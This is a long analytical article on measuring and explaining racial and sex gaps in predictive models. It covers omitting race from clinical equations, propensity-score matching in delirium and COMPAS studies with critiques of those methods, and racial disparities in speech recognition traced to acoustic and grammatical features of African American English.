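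Subtracting part of the COMPAS score left the other weights fixed, whereas a retrained model could put more weight on prior arrests or other correlates of neighborhood and restore some of the gap. COMPAS also uses answers about friends and drug use that Jabri did not have. If these answers vary by neighborhood, the subtraction also removed some of their effect.

### Reading a changed or unchanged gap

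If omitting the attribute changes a gap, and the training was properly controlled, the model was using the attribute. The test doesn't show why the attribute was useful. In the Boston data, race may have stood in for doctors' habits or unrecorded differences in illness. In the cancer data, it may have stood in for unequal access to care.

An unchanged gap is harder to interpret. In Khor and colleagues' study, the gap in negative predictive value barely changed (5.1 points without race and 4.8 with it), although including race changed the error rates of every group. Someone who checked only that gap would have concluded that including race had no effect. Comparing models with and without race can also miss the role of race when the other covariates together reveal a patient's race, as the first section explained.

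Checking calibration within each group helps with the first problem. Race-blind models misestimated Black patients' risks in both cancer studies, which suggests that race carried information the other inputs lacked. Checking calibration doesn't help with the second problem, because a model that can infer race from its covariates may be well calibrated in every group.

These results support including race when the outcome is a disease and a race-blind model underestimates a group's risk, because that group could then miss screening or follow-up. The argument is weaker when the outcome is a clinician's decision, as in Boston. Recorded cancer recurrences can also depend on care. Khor and colleagues identified them from diagnosis codes and patterns of care, so a group with less follow-up could appear to have fewer recurrences.

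Measuring the factors race stands in for may be a better solution. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) repeated the omission test while adding covariates to equations that predict healthy lung capacity. They trained the equations on British volunteers and also tested them on Americans. The table shows how much adding race reduced the average error for Black participants.

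| Other inputs | British data | American data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and height | 47% | 30% |
| Plus sitting height | 43% | 21% |
| Plus waist circumference | 40% | 1% |

In the American data, adding race barely improved the equations once they included two body measurements. This may be partly because the British weights for race transferred poorly. The British data had no Hispanic category, so the equations with race treated Hispanic Americans as "Other", which raised their average error by 22% when the only other inputs were age, sex and height. In the British data, adding race still reduced the error by 40% when the equations included both measurements, so without race they lacked most of the information it provided there.

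## Delirium prediction, where matching reversed the gap

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion and poor attention that often follows surgery or serious illness. The most effective prevention takes a lot of nursing time, so hospitals want to know which patients need it most. In a 2022 study, Tripathi and colleagues looked for gaps by race, sex and age in models that predict delirium. At their own hospital, removing these three attributes from the model changed almost nothing, but comparing patients with similar records reversed the gap by race.

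One dataset covered 12,699 surgical patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, the site of the 2020 surgical study, where staff checked for delirium with a standard bedside test. The other covered 48,435 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, and the team identified delirium there from diagnosis codes. They trained random forests on 70% of the patients and tested the models on bootstrap samples of the rest.

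In St Louis the average sensitivity was 77%. The table shows how far each group was from the average, in percentage points (hundredths for AUROC).

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all test patients | −4 | +2 |
| Sensitivity, matched patients | +5 | −5 |
| AUROC, all test patients | −1 | +1 |
| AUROC, matched patients | +2 | −2 |
| Sensitivity without race, sex and age, all test patients | −4 | +2 |
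| Sensitivity without race, sex and age, matched patients | +3 | −3 |

The model's sensitivity for delirium was 6 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, but 10 points lower in the matched sample. The gap also reversed in the model without race, so the model's use of race can't be the whole cause. Using the same threshold for both groups can't be the whole cause either, because the gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also reversed.

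The same thing did not happen in MIMIC-III. There, matched Black patients still had a slightly higher sensitivity than matched White patients. (The study lists several matched figures per group, and this reading pairs the ones that mirror each other.)

### The study's summary and its own figures

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that "matching reduces the discrepancy in most cases". Their summary table gives the AUROC gap between the best and worst groups before and after matching.

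| | With the attributes | Without the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, race | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| MIMIC-III, sex | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| MIMIC-III, age | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0 |
| St Louis, race | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| St Louis, sex | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| St Louis, age | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.04 → 0 |

After matching, the spread fell in three of the twelve comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in six. All three falls were by age, so matching never reduced the spread by race or sex.

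The spread between groups can stay the same while their order reverses. In St Louis, with the attributes omitted, the spread by race was 0.02 both before and after matching, but White patients went from last to first. Tripathi and colleagues caution that these summaries don't show which group is worse off.

The study marks most of its differences as statistically significant, but this is weak evidence because the test treats 150 bootstrap samples as 150 separate measurements. Drawing more samples would eventually make almost any difference significant. Before matching, for example, the AUROC for White patients was 0.01 below average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the samples. The study marks this difference as significant, though it could easily be chance.

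### From a score to a matched sample

Matching starts with the propensity score, which Tripathi and colleagues estimated with logistic regression on the patients' recorded characteristics. The score model should be flexible enough to capture how the groups differ, but one that is too flexible can memorize each patient's group. Its scores are then all close to zero or one, and no patient seems to have a match in the other group. A single variable that reveals the group, such as ideal weight in the surgical study or the urine pregnancy test in these records, can have the same effect.

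The analyst then sets the caliper, the maximum difference in scores allowed between matched patients. Without one, matching pairs each Black patient with the White patient whose score is nearest, however far apart the scores are. *Propensity Score Matching* (Wan, 2024) cites evidence that the usual caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removes over 90% of the bias due to recorded covariates.

The next choice is whether a person can be a partner more than once. According to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, most researchers pair people one to one without replacement, so each person is used once. Partners then run short at scores where the group that is smaller overall outnumbers the other. Among 100 patients with a score of 0.7 for being Black, 70 are Black and 30 are White, so 40 Black patients must go unmatched or take a partner with a different score. *On the inconsistency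 of matching without replacement* (2019) warns that confidence intervals don't reflect the resulting bias. Matching with replacement avoids the shortage, but a few White patients may then be matched to many Black patients, and a model error on one of those White patients counts many times.

In matching without replacement, the order matters too, because an early patient can take the partner a later one needed. In *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) warn that matching in random order can give quite different results from the same data, which lets an analyst choose a convenient result.

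Finally, the analyst checks whether the matched groups are actually similar. The usual measure for each covariate is the standardized mean difference,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation in each group. A common rule accepts values between −0.1 and 0.1. If matched Black patients are 58 years old on average and matched White patients 60, with a standard deviation of 16 years in both groups, $d$ is −0.125 and age fails the check. The analyst would then revise the score model and match again. Passing is not proof of balance, since two groups can have the same average age although one is mostly middle-aged and the other a mixture of young and old.

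Tripathi and colleagues report no caliper, balance check or number of matched patients for the delirium models, so it is unclear whether their matched Black and White patients had similar records.

### Whom the matched sample represents

Even perfect matching can reverse a gap, as an earlier example showed. Whether it does can depend on which group's patients the analyst starts with. Suppose half the patients of each kind develop delirium, and a model detects it at the following rates.

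| Sensitivity | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency surgery | 90% | 80% |
| Planned surgery | 65% | 75% |

Emergency surgery accounts for 20% of the White patients and 80% of the Black patients. The overall gap therefore depends on which mix of emergency and non-emergency surgery the analyst uses to compare the groups.

| Mix of surgery | White | Black | Higher sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
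| Each group's own | 70% | 79% | Black, by 9 points |
| The Black patients' mix | 85% | 79% | White, by 6 points |
| The White patients' mix | 70% | 76% | Black, by 6 points |

The second row comes from matching every Black patient to a White patient, and the third from matching every White patient to a Black patient. The second row measures the gap among patients like the hospital's Black patients, and the third measures it among patients like its White patients, so neither is the single true gap.

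The St Louis test set had 2,747 White and 971 Black patients, so one-to-one matching must have discarded most of the White patients. If most Black patients were matched, the matched figures describe patients similar to the Black patients in the test set. The study gives only how far each group's sensitivity was from the average, and matching can change that average, so we can't tell whether sensitivity rose among White patients, fell among Black patients, or both.

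If the average rates were about the same in the matched sample as in the full test set, the published sensitivities, false positive rates and positive predictive values imply that about 51% of matched Black patients and 44% of matched White patients had delirium, compared with 54% and 44% in the full test set. So either the recorded covariates explain little of the difference in delirium prevalence between Black and White patients, or the matching did not balance those covariates well.

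Discarding patients also makes the estimates less precise. If all 971 Black patients were matched, the standard error of the sensitivity gap would be about 3 points, and a 10-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The team required only 100 patients after matching. With 100 pairs, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the reversal could easily be due to chance.

### Patients with missing records

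Tripathi and colleagues suggest that missing data may explain some of the drop in apparent unfairness after matching. Patients missing a lot of data may be hard to match, and the model probably predicts less accurately for them. If matching excludes these patients, it also removes some of the model's errors from the evaluation.

For example, suppose 25% of Black patients and 5% of White patients have incomplete records, and the model detects 50% of delirium cases in those patients and 80% in the rest. Sensitivity is then 72.5% for Black patients and 78.5% for White patients. Matching only the patients with complete records gives 80% for both groups, so the comparison no longer shows the 6-point gap that still exists among all the hospital's patients.

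Filling in the missing values keeps these patients in the analysis, but it may match them on guesses. The analyst can also add an indicator for each missing entry to the propensity model, so that patients with incomplete records tend to be compared with each other. This makes sense if a laboratory test is missing for the same reason in both groups, but less so if doctors order the test less often for Black patients, because matching would then treat a difference in care as an ordinary covariate.

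### The objection to matching on propensity scores

*Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (King and Nielsen, 2019) argues that matching on propensity scores can make groups less similar. It compares two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomized experiment, chance alone decides who gets a treatment, so the groups are similar only on average. In a fully blocked experiment, researchers first pair people with the same covariates and then randomize within each pair, so the groups are identical on those covariates. Propensity score matching imitates the completely randomized experiment, because two people can have the same score and very different covariates.

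Once the groups are about as balanced as a randomized experiment would make them, tightening the caliper further removes people more or less at random, which can make the groups less balanced. King and Nielsen illustrate this with two perfectly balanced groups, each containing one man and one woman. Half the time, dropping one person at random from each group leaves a man in one and a woman in the other.

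King and Nielsen found the same pattern in real data. In a survey of 3,141 Kenyans about civic education, stricter matching on the propensity score made the groups less alike from the first step. Matching on distance across all the covariates kept improving the balance, and so did coarsened exact matching, which sorts each covariate into broad bins and compares only people in the same bins. They also reviewed 230 applied articles that used propensity score matching and found that researchers repeatedly checked the balance and revised the score in only 6% of them.

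They also argue that the leftover imbalance causes bias. In a simulation, they fitted 512 regression models to each matched dataset. As the caliper tightened, the estimates first came closer together and then spread apart. If a researcher who favors large effects reported the largest estimate, that estimate would become more biased as the spread grew.

Wan replies that the leftover differences are due to chance and cancel out over many pairs. King and Nielsen's measure counts every difference as positive, so it can't show this canceling. In Wan's simulations, with 1,500 people in each of 5,000 datasets, the average signed difference stayed near zero as the caliper shrank below the usual width. The share of datasets with a large imbalance in one direction or the other grew, as happens in small randomized trials. Wan adds that choosing the largest of 512 estimates is biased in any design, so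 the resulting bias is little evidence about matching. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching as an Alternative* (2026) makes the same criticism. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* adds that matching on the covariates themselves would make the shortage of partners worse.

Wan's reply answers the claim of systematic bias, but it is less reassuring for an auditor checking one model on one hospital's records. An imbalance that would average out over 5,000 datasets can still distort the gap in the only dataset available. Even an auditor who doesn't fit 512 regressions can choose among calipers, score models, matching orders and error measures. It is sensible to make these choices before looking at the errors, stop at the usual caliper, and report the balance and the number of pairs.

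### How strong an unobserved trait would have to be

Neither side claims that matching balances unobserved traits. Paul Rosenbaum, co-inventor of the propensity score, devised a way to estimate how strong such a trait would have to be to explain a result. It uses a number, Γ (gamma), to limit how strongly the trait can be associated with group membership among people with the same recorded covariates. A Γ of 1 means there is no association, while a Γ of 2 means that having the trait can at most double or halve someone's odds of being in one of the groups.

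Suppose an analyst matches Black and White patients, and in 100 pairs the model is wrong about exactly one of the two patients. In 70 of these pairs it is the Black patient. Pairs in which the model is right or wrong about both patients don't help to show a difference. If errors had nothing to do with race or the trait, each of the 100 pairs would be a coin toss. With an unobserved trait, the chance that the error falls on the Black patient could be as high as

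$$\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

The analyst uses this worst case to calculate the probability of 70 or more such pairs.

| Γ | Highest chance that the error is on the Black patient | Probability of 70 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.025 |
| 1.6 | 62% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.28 |

The result stays significant at the usual 5% level up to a Γ of about 1.6. A trait found in 62% of the Black patients and 50% of the White patients would be about that strong. To explain the result, the trait would also have to determine almost completely which patient the model gets wrong, because the calculation assumes the worst case. The bound shows how strong such a trait would need to be but doesn't show that one exists.

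Rosenbaum designed his method for studies of treatments, where an unobserved trait, rather than the treatment, might explain an apparent effect. In a study of error gaps, that trait may be the cause the analyst is looking for. A model that doesn't use group membership gives exactly matched patients the same score, so any remaining gap that isn't due to chance must come from differences in their outcomes or in how staff recorded them. The bound can help the analyst judge whether a suspected trait, such as education or the language a patient speaks, differs enough between the groups to account for the gap.

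### Matching on consequences of race or sex

Medical researchers usually match on things that happened before the treatment. Race and sex come before almost everything in a medical record, so many of the covariates may partly result from them. For example, discrimination in hiring can affect who gets insurance through an employer.

Suppose a model misses 40% of cases among uninsured patients and 20% among insured patients, whatever their race. If 40% of Black patients and 20% of White patients are uninsured, and cases are equally common in all these groups, the model misses 28% of cases among Black patients and 24% among White patients. Matching on insurance removes the gap, because the model does equally well for Black and White patients with the same insurance. But it would be wrong to conclude that race has nothing to do with the errors, since the model still misses a larger share of cases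 among Black patients because more of them are uninsured.

Matching on a consequence can also create a difference that wasn't there. Suppose half the patients in each group are severely ill, but the records don't show who. Doctors refer all the severely ill White patients and half the mildly ill ones to a specialist, but only 80% of the severely ill Black patients and 10% of the mildly ill ones. Among patients with a previous specialist visit, 67% of the White patients and 89% of the Black patients are severely ill. Matching on previous visits would therefore compare sicker Black patients with healthier White patients, although the groups are equally ill overall.

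The St Louis predictors include several records of earlier care, such as time spent in intensive care before surgery. If these were also in the propensity model, they could have contributed to the reversal, but the study doesn't test this. Tripathi and colleagues note that the propensity score contained no social factors that could stand in for race. They suggest studying insurance and language as further protected attributes, which would show gaps by insurance and language instead of removing them through matching.

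A gap that remains after matching on everything in the record is thus a gap between people whose recorded earlier care and circumstances were similar. An analyst who also wants to know how much inequality earlier in life contributes could match first on age alone, then on age, insurance and previous care, and compare the two gaps. The referral problem could still affect the second gap.

### Counterparts in intensive care and criminal justice

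*Counterpart Fairness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes CFair, which adds a second step to propensity matching. Among people with similar propensity scores, it selects the pairs whose whole records are most alike, using a distance learned from the data. This addresses part of King and Nielsen's objection. In records of 990 Black and 9,254 White sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of MIMIC-III, 10 of 16 features differed significantly between the groups. Matching on the score alone left 5 significant differences, and adding the distance step left none. Matching shrinks the sample, which makes differences harder to detect, but the average differences also shrank for 14 of the 16 features.

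The team then tested random forests on these counterparts. One predicted which breathing support sepsis patients were receiving (none, supplemental oxygen or invasive ventilation). The other predicted re-arrest from the COMPAS data, which cover 5,153 Black and 3,579 White defendants. The gap in sensitivity grew from 0.10 to 0.27 for the sepsis patients and from 0.16 to 0.44 for the defendants. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing whole groups can make signs of bias against similar people harder to see.

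The sepsis result is weak evidence for that. CFair reports the size of a gap without its sign, so chance differences in either direction count as a gap, and these differences are larger in small samples. For supplemental oxygen, sensitivity among the counterparts averaged 8% for Black patients and 31% for White patients, with standard deviations of 16 and 36 points across five rounds of testing. A formula in the study's appendix implies that variation that large would produce an average gap of about 31 points even if the true rates were equal, which is more than the reported gap of 23. The study's p-value of below 0.001 comes from a test that compares the model's predictions for each pair, not its sensitivity.

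The COMPAS result is too large to dismiss in this way. It is also a reversal, which the unsigned gap hides.

| Share of re-arrests the model predicted | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 59% | 45% |
| Counterparts | 27% | 70% |

These figures put the original gap at 14 points, slightly below the 16 in the study's main table. As in the delirium study, a changed population could explain the reversal, since Black defendants who closely resemble White defendants may be unusual. But the model's average predictions for Black and White counterparts also differed by 0.44. If race was not an input to the forest, the counterparts must still have differed in some other input it used.

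Wang and colleagues had also planned to use two other public datasets, on income (Adult) and credit (German Credit). They dropped both because the two groups' propensity scores did not overlap. In each dataset, a random forest had identified everyone's race or sex perfectly. Items such as age and working hours are unlikely to predict race perfectly, so the forest may have memorized the people it was trained on. If so, the lack of overlap came from the forest rather than from real differences between the groups.

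### Using matches to repair a model

In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found matches in the Adult data for only 19% of the test set when they compared men and women. The model's sensitivity in identifying people who earned over $50,000 differed between men and women by 23 points in the full test set and by 3 points in the matched part. The sensitivity gap fell in seven of eight comparisons across six public datasets, and the gap in average predictions fell to zero in all eight.

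That last result is uninformative. In the team's published algorithm, the score model appears to predict the outcome, such as high income, rather than sex or race. If so, each pair consists of a man and a woman with nearly the same predicted chance of a high income, and this choice of pairs makes the average predictions equal. This resembles balancing the model's score R, which tests calibration between the groups. The result doesn't show that the matched people had similar records, or that differences in their records caused the original gap.

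Peng and colleagues treat the unmatched people as the likely victims of discrimination. Their method, FairMatch, gives the two groups different thresholds among unmatched people and changes nothing for matched people. The table shows the gap in sensitivity, in points, for a logistic regression before and after FairMatch. The last column shows the gap with exponentiated gradient reduction, an existing method that builds a fairness requirement into training.

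| | Unrepaired | FairMatch | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Adult (income), race | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest), sex | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest), race | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| German Credit, sex | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| MEPS (use of medical care), race | 23 | 4 | 5 |

FairMatch narrowed every gap in the table, but it did better than the existing method only on the medical survey. Adjusting thresholds can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. For Adult by sex, sensitivity rose from 59% to 73%, but the share of people flagged as high earners who actually were high earners fell from 73% to 65%. Separate thresholds can narrow a sensitivity gap whatever its source, so a smaller gap afterward is not evidence that the unmatched people had suffered discrimination.

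## Speech recognition, where speakers were matched and then compared on identical phrases

Speech recognition systems turn recorded speech into text for dictation, captions and voice assistants. These systems don't receive the speaker's race as an input, so researchers can't flip, scramble or omit it. To find out why a system makes more errors for Black speakers, researchers have to compare recordings that are alike in some ways and different in others.

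The systems of the 2010s generally had two parts. An acoustic model estimated how well a sequence of words $w$ fits the recorded sounds, and a language model estimated how likely people are to say those words at all. The system chose the words with the highest product of the two:

$$\hat w = \arg\max_w \; P(\text{sounds} \mid w)\, P(w)$$

Either the acoustic model or the language model could cause an error gap. Many Black Americans speak African American English to some degree, which has its own regular pronunciation ("tes'" for "test") and grammar ("he a pastor" for "he's a pastor"). An acoustic model trained mostly on other speakers might match "tes'" to the name "Tess". A language model trained mostly on standard English might favor "he's a pastor" even when the speaker left out the verb.

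The usual measure of performance is the word error rate. It compares the system's text with a human transcript of $N$ words and counts the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If someone says "he a pastor" and the system writes "he's a pastor", one word in three is wrong and the rate is 33%.

### Matching on age, gender and length

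Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded. The Black speakers came from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and the small town of Princeville, North Carolina. The White speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The team cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke.

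They then matched the snippets on a propensity score computed from the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They used each snippet at most once and set the caliper at 0.001, one-fiftieth of the caliper in the St Louis surgical study. Just under half of the snippets were matched, leaving 2,141 from each group, spoken by 73 Black and 42 White speakers.

The average word error rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple's the most (0.45 and 0.23). The error rate exceeded 0.5 for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the White speakers', a level at which a transcript could be considered useless.

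The published standard errors, 0.004 and 0.003, seem to be calculated as if every snippet were independent, although the average speaker supplied dozens of them. This matters little, because even if all of a speaker's snippets had exactly the same error rate, the standard error of the 16-point gap would be only about 3 points.

Age, gender and snippet length can't explain the gap, because the matched groups hardly differed on them. But the recordings the system transcribed could still differ between groups in word choice, grammar, pronunciation or the interviewers' equipment, because the matching didn't control for these.

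The size of the racial gap also depends on the mix of men and women, because the gap is larger among men. The average error rate was 0.41 for Black men and 0.21 for White men, a gap of 20 percentage points. It was 0.30 for Black women and 0.17 for White women, a gap of 13 points.

### Ruling out the words

Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether Black speakers used more words that were missing from the systems' vocabularies. The companies don't publish these vocabularies, so the team estimated each one by listing every word that appeared at least once in that system's transcripts. For Google's system, the list covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers said and 98.6% of those White speakers said. The figures for the other systems were similar.

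Next they looked at grammar and word order through perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words a language model has to choose from at each point. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model $M$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} \log P_M(x_i \mid x_{i-1}, \dots, x_1)\right)$$

Lower perplexity means that the text is easier to predict. The companies' language models were secret too, so the team used three public ones. Under all three, the Black speakers' words were easier to predict on average. With GPT-2, for example, perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers. This is probably partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651, against 6,280 for the white speakers).

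Individual phrases gave a different result. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 on "he a pastor" and 67 on "he's a pastor". Such phrases are rare, so an average over all words can hide the difference. A linguist coded 150 of the Black speakers' snippets for features of African American English. The snippets averaged 47 words, with 3.5 features of pronunciation but only 0.5 of grammar.

Finally, the team looked for phrases of at least five words that a Black and a White speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". They found 206 matched utterances. The language model's word probabilities should affect both speakers equally because the words are the same.

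| Word error rate on identical phrases | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.9 |

The error rate for Black speakers was roughly double that for white speakers in every system except Google's. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap comes mainly from the acoustic models, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

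The paper describes the gap on identical phrases as equally large. The ratio of error rates is similar, averaging about 2.0 on these phrases and 1.8 on the full snippets, but the difference is smaller, at 10 percentage points instead of 16. The other 6 points could reflect grammar, or short common phrases may be easier to transcribe whoever says them.

The comparison also included only phrases that speakers from both groups had said word for word, and few White speakers in California would say "he a pastor". It therefore leaves out most of the sentences in which grammar could cause errors, much as matching in St Louis left out the gynecology patients. It shows that a gap can arise without any difference in grammar, but it can't rule out that grammar adds to the gap in ordinary speech.

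### Different regions and different recorders

Even when speakers say identical phrases, they may be recorded with different microphones. The groups also came from opposite sides of the country, so some of the gap could reflect regional accents shared by Black and White people in the same area. The table gives the median error rate and dialect density (the number of African American English features per word) at each site.

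| Site | Speakers | Median error rate | Dialect density | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 0.38 | 0.19 | cassette, 2004 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.31 | 0.088 | digital, 2016 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 0.20 | 0.047 | digital, 2016 |
| Sacramento | 17 White | 0.18 | not coded | digital, 2014 |
| Humboldt | 25 White | 0.15 | not coded | digital, 2017 |

Black speakers in Rochester had an error rate close to that of White speakers in Sacramento, and they used the fewest features of African American English. This suggests that the systems had trouble with a way of speaking that is more common among Black Americans, and that race mattered only because it correlates with that way of speaking. But Rochester contributed only 13 speakers. The linguist also didn't code the White speakers for dialect features, so the data can't show whether Black and White speakers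 with the same dialect density have the same error rate.

Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge the difference in region but think dialect is the better explanation, because error rates rose with dialect density and the two California sites gave similar results despite being very different places. They also think the cassettes in Princeville are unlikely to affect their main results.

That last judgment now looks too strong. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on a later and larger version of the same collection of Black speakers' interviews. Whisper's error rate on the taped Princeville interviews was 56%. They then tested it on 316 utterances from a documentary in which Princeville residents talk about everyday life in much the same kind of interview, but recorded on professional equipment.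 The error rate fell to 29%, close to the 25% to 27% for digital recordings from two sites in Georgia.

Filmmakers may choose people who speak clearly, so recording quality may not explain the whole 27-point difference. Li and colleagues also trained a small language model on the transcripts from each site, and Princeville was the hardest site to predict for every model trained elsewhere. Princeville therefore had both the worst recordings and the most distinctive language, and the interviews alone can't separate the two causes.

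Tape recording can't explain the gap in Washington, where the 2016 interviews were recorded digitally and the median error rate was still 13 points higher than in Sacramento. Region could explain it, which a study could check by drawing both groups from one region.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, with four speakers from each of four ethnic groups, all recorded under similar conditions. Each speaker read the same words aloud in the sentence "write ___ today". The team tested four commercial systems in 2022.

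| Word error rate | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

The average gap between African American and White speakers was 5 points, so a gap can exist without any difference in region. The gap in 2020 was 16 points, but this smaller gap doesn't show that region caused the rest. Another possible reason is that people speak more carefully when they read from a list. During the task, African American speakers dropped final consonants about 8 times each, and White speakers nearly 9 times.

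With four speakers in each group, one unusual voice could produce a 5-point difference. Scott and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, which would require nearly identical error rates among the speakers within each group. They also say that the gaps were consistent across systems, but IBM's system made as many errors for African American speakers as for White speakers.

Their explanation, that the systems handle certain vowels badly, rests on very few cases. Only 13 of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on African American speakers coincided with the three pronunciation features the team counted. Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) had found in *Uneven success* that features of this kind accounted for 20% of the errors Microsoft's system made.

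### Measuring speech instead of race

Averages by group can mislead if a few speakers have very high error rates, or if one group's recordings are noisier. To deal with both problems, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a mixed-effects Poisson regression, which treats the number of errors in utterance $j$ by speaker $i$ as a random count with mean $\lambda_{ij}$:

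$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{g(i)} + r_i + \theta^\top x_{ij}$$

Here $N_{ij}$ is the number of words, $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the effect of the speaker's group, and $r_i$ is a random amount by which the speaker differs from others in the group. The last term contains measured properties of the utterance, such as background noise or pronunciation. If those properties caused the gap, including them should shrink the difference between the groups' effects.

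In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this model to Fair-Speech, a public set of voice commands that 593 people in the United States recorded for Meta. They included only the group and the speaker, so their analysis still used race rather than features of speech. The estimated error rate for Black speakers was about twice that for White speakers, although the raw rates were much closer, at 4.9% and 4.0%.

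The two results can both be right, because the regression describes a typical speaker. If nine speakers have error rates of 2% and a tenth has 22%, the average is 4% but the typical rate is 2%. A few speakers with unusually high error rates in the White group could explain the difference, although Veliche and colleagues don't say whether there were any. Men also supplied many more of the Black group's recordings than women did, and men had higher error rates overall, so part of the doubled rate may reflect gender.

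Their comparison of two of Meta's own systems is more informative about the source of the gap. A system trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video had error rates of 14.2% for Black speakers and 6.3% for White speakers. Another, trained on over 2 million hours, had the rates of 4.9% and 4.0% mentioned above. This fits the view that the first system's training data included too little speech like that of the Black speakers. But the second system was also almost six times as large, so the extra data may not be the only reason for the improvement.

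Another approach is to study only Black speakers and ask which features of their speech are associated with errors. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, used interviews conducted with 68 people in Washington in 1968 and 1969. They examined words that speakers can shorten, such as "cold" to "col'" or "walking" to "walkin'". A program aligned each recording with its transcript and labeled each such word as full or reduced.

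The study then compared error rates for utterances with full and reduced forms, allowing for differences between speakers and between words. All the speakers came from the same city and the same set of recordings, so neither region nor race could produce a difference.

Reduced forms raised the word error rate by 2 to 4 points. The increase was about the same with or without a separate language model, even though the team had trained that model on transcripts that included the test interviews, which should have made their wording easier to predict. Reduced pronunciation therefore causes some extra errors, but far too few to explain a 16-point gap by itself.

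### The missing verb "be"

Work from 2020 already suggested that grammar matters as well. In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) studied habitual "be", which marks something a person does regularly, as in "he be working". Two systems made more errors on this "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be".

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) directly compared a grammatical feature with a pronunciation feature, using 10,036 utterances by 223 Black speakers from eight sets of interviews. The grammatical feature was a missing "is" or "are", as in "they almost alike". The pronunciation feature was a dropped consonant at the end of a word, as in "tes'". The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to an utterance's word error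 rate in five freely available systems.

| System | Overall error rate | Missing "is" or "are" | Dropped final consonant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training | 56.4% | +9.7 | +0.8 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training | 55.3% | +13.6 | +0.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9% | +11.1 | +1.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1% | +13.0 | +2.9 |
| Whisper, smallest English version | 28.5% | +11.7 | +0.5 |

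The missing verb raised the error rate substantially in every system. The dropped consonant had a statistically significant effect on the error rate only in the large wav2vec model, although all five systems were more likely to get the shortened word itself wrong. The larger or better-trained version of each system had a lower overall error rate, but it was not consistently less affected by either feature.

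When both features could occur in the same utterance, their effects added up. To test this, Mojarad and Tang fitted a model of the form

$$\text{WER} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 B + \beta_3\, C B + \dots$$

where $C$ marks a dropped consonant and $B$ a missing verb. If one feature made the other more harmful, the last term would matter, and leaving it out would give a worse fit. In all five systems the model fitted about as well without it. The estimates are imprecise, so the combined effect could still be about 8 points smaller or 4 points larger than the sum. And since dropped consonants barely changed the error rate of whole utterances, there was little for a missing verb to amplify.

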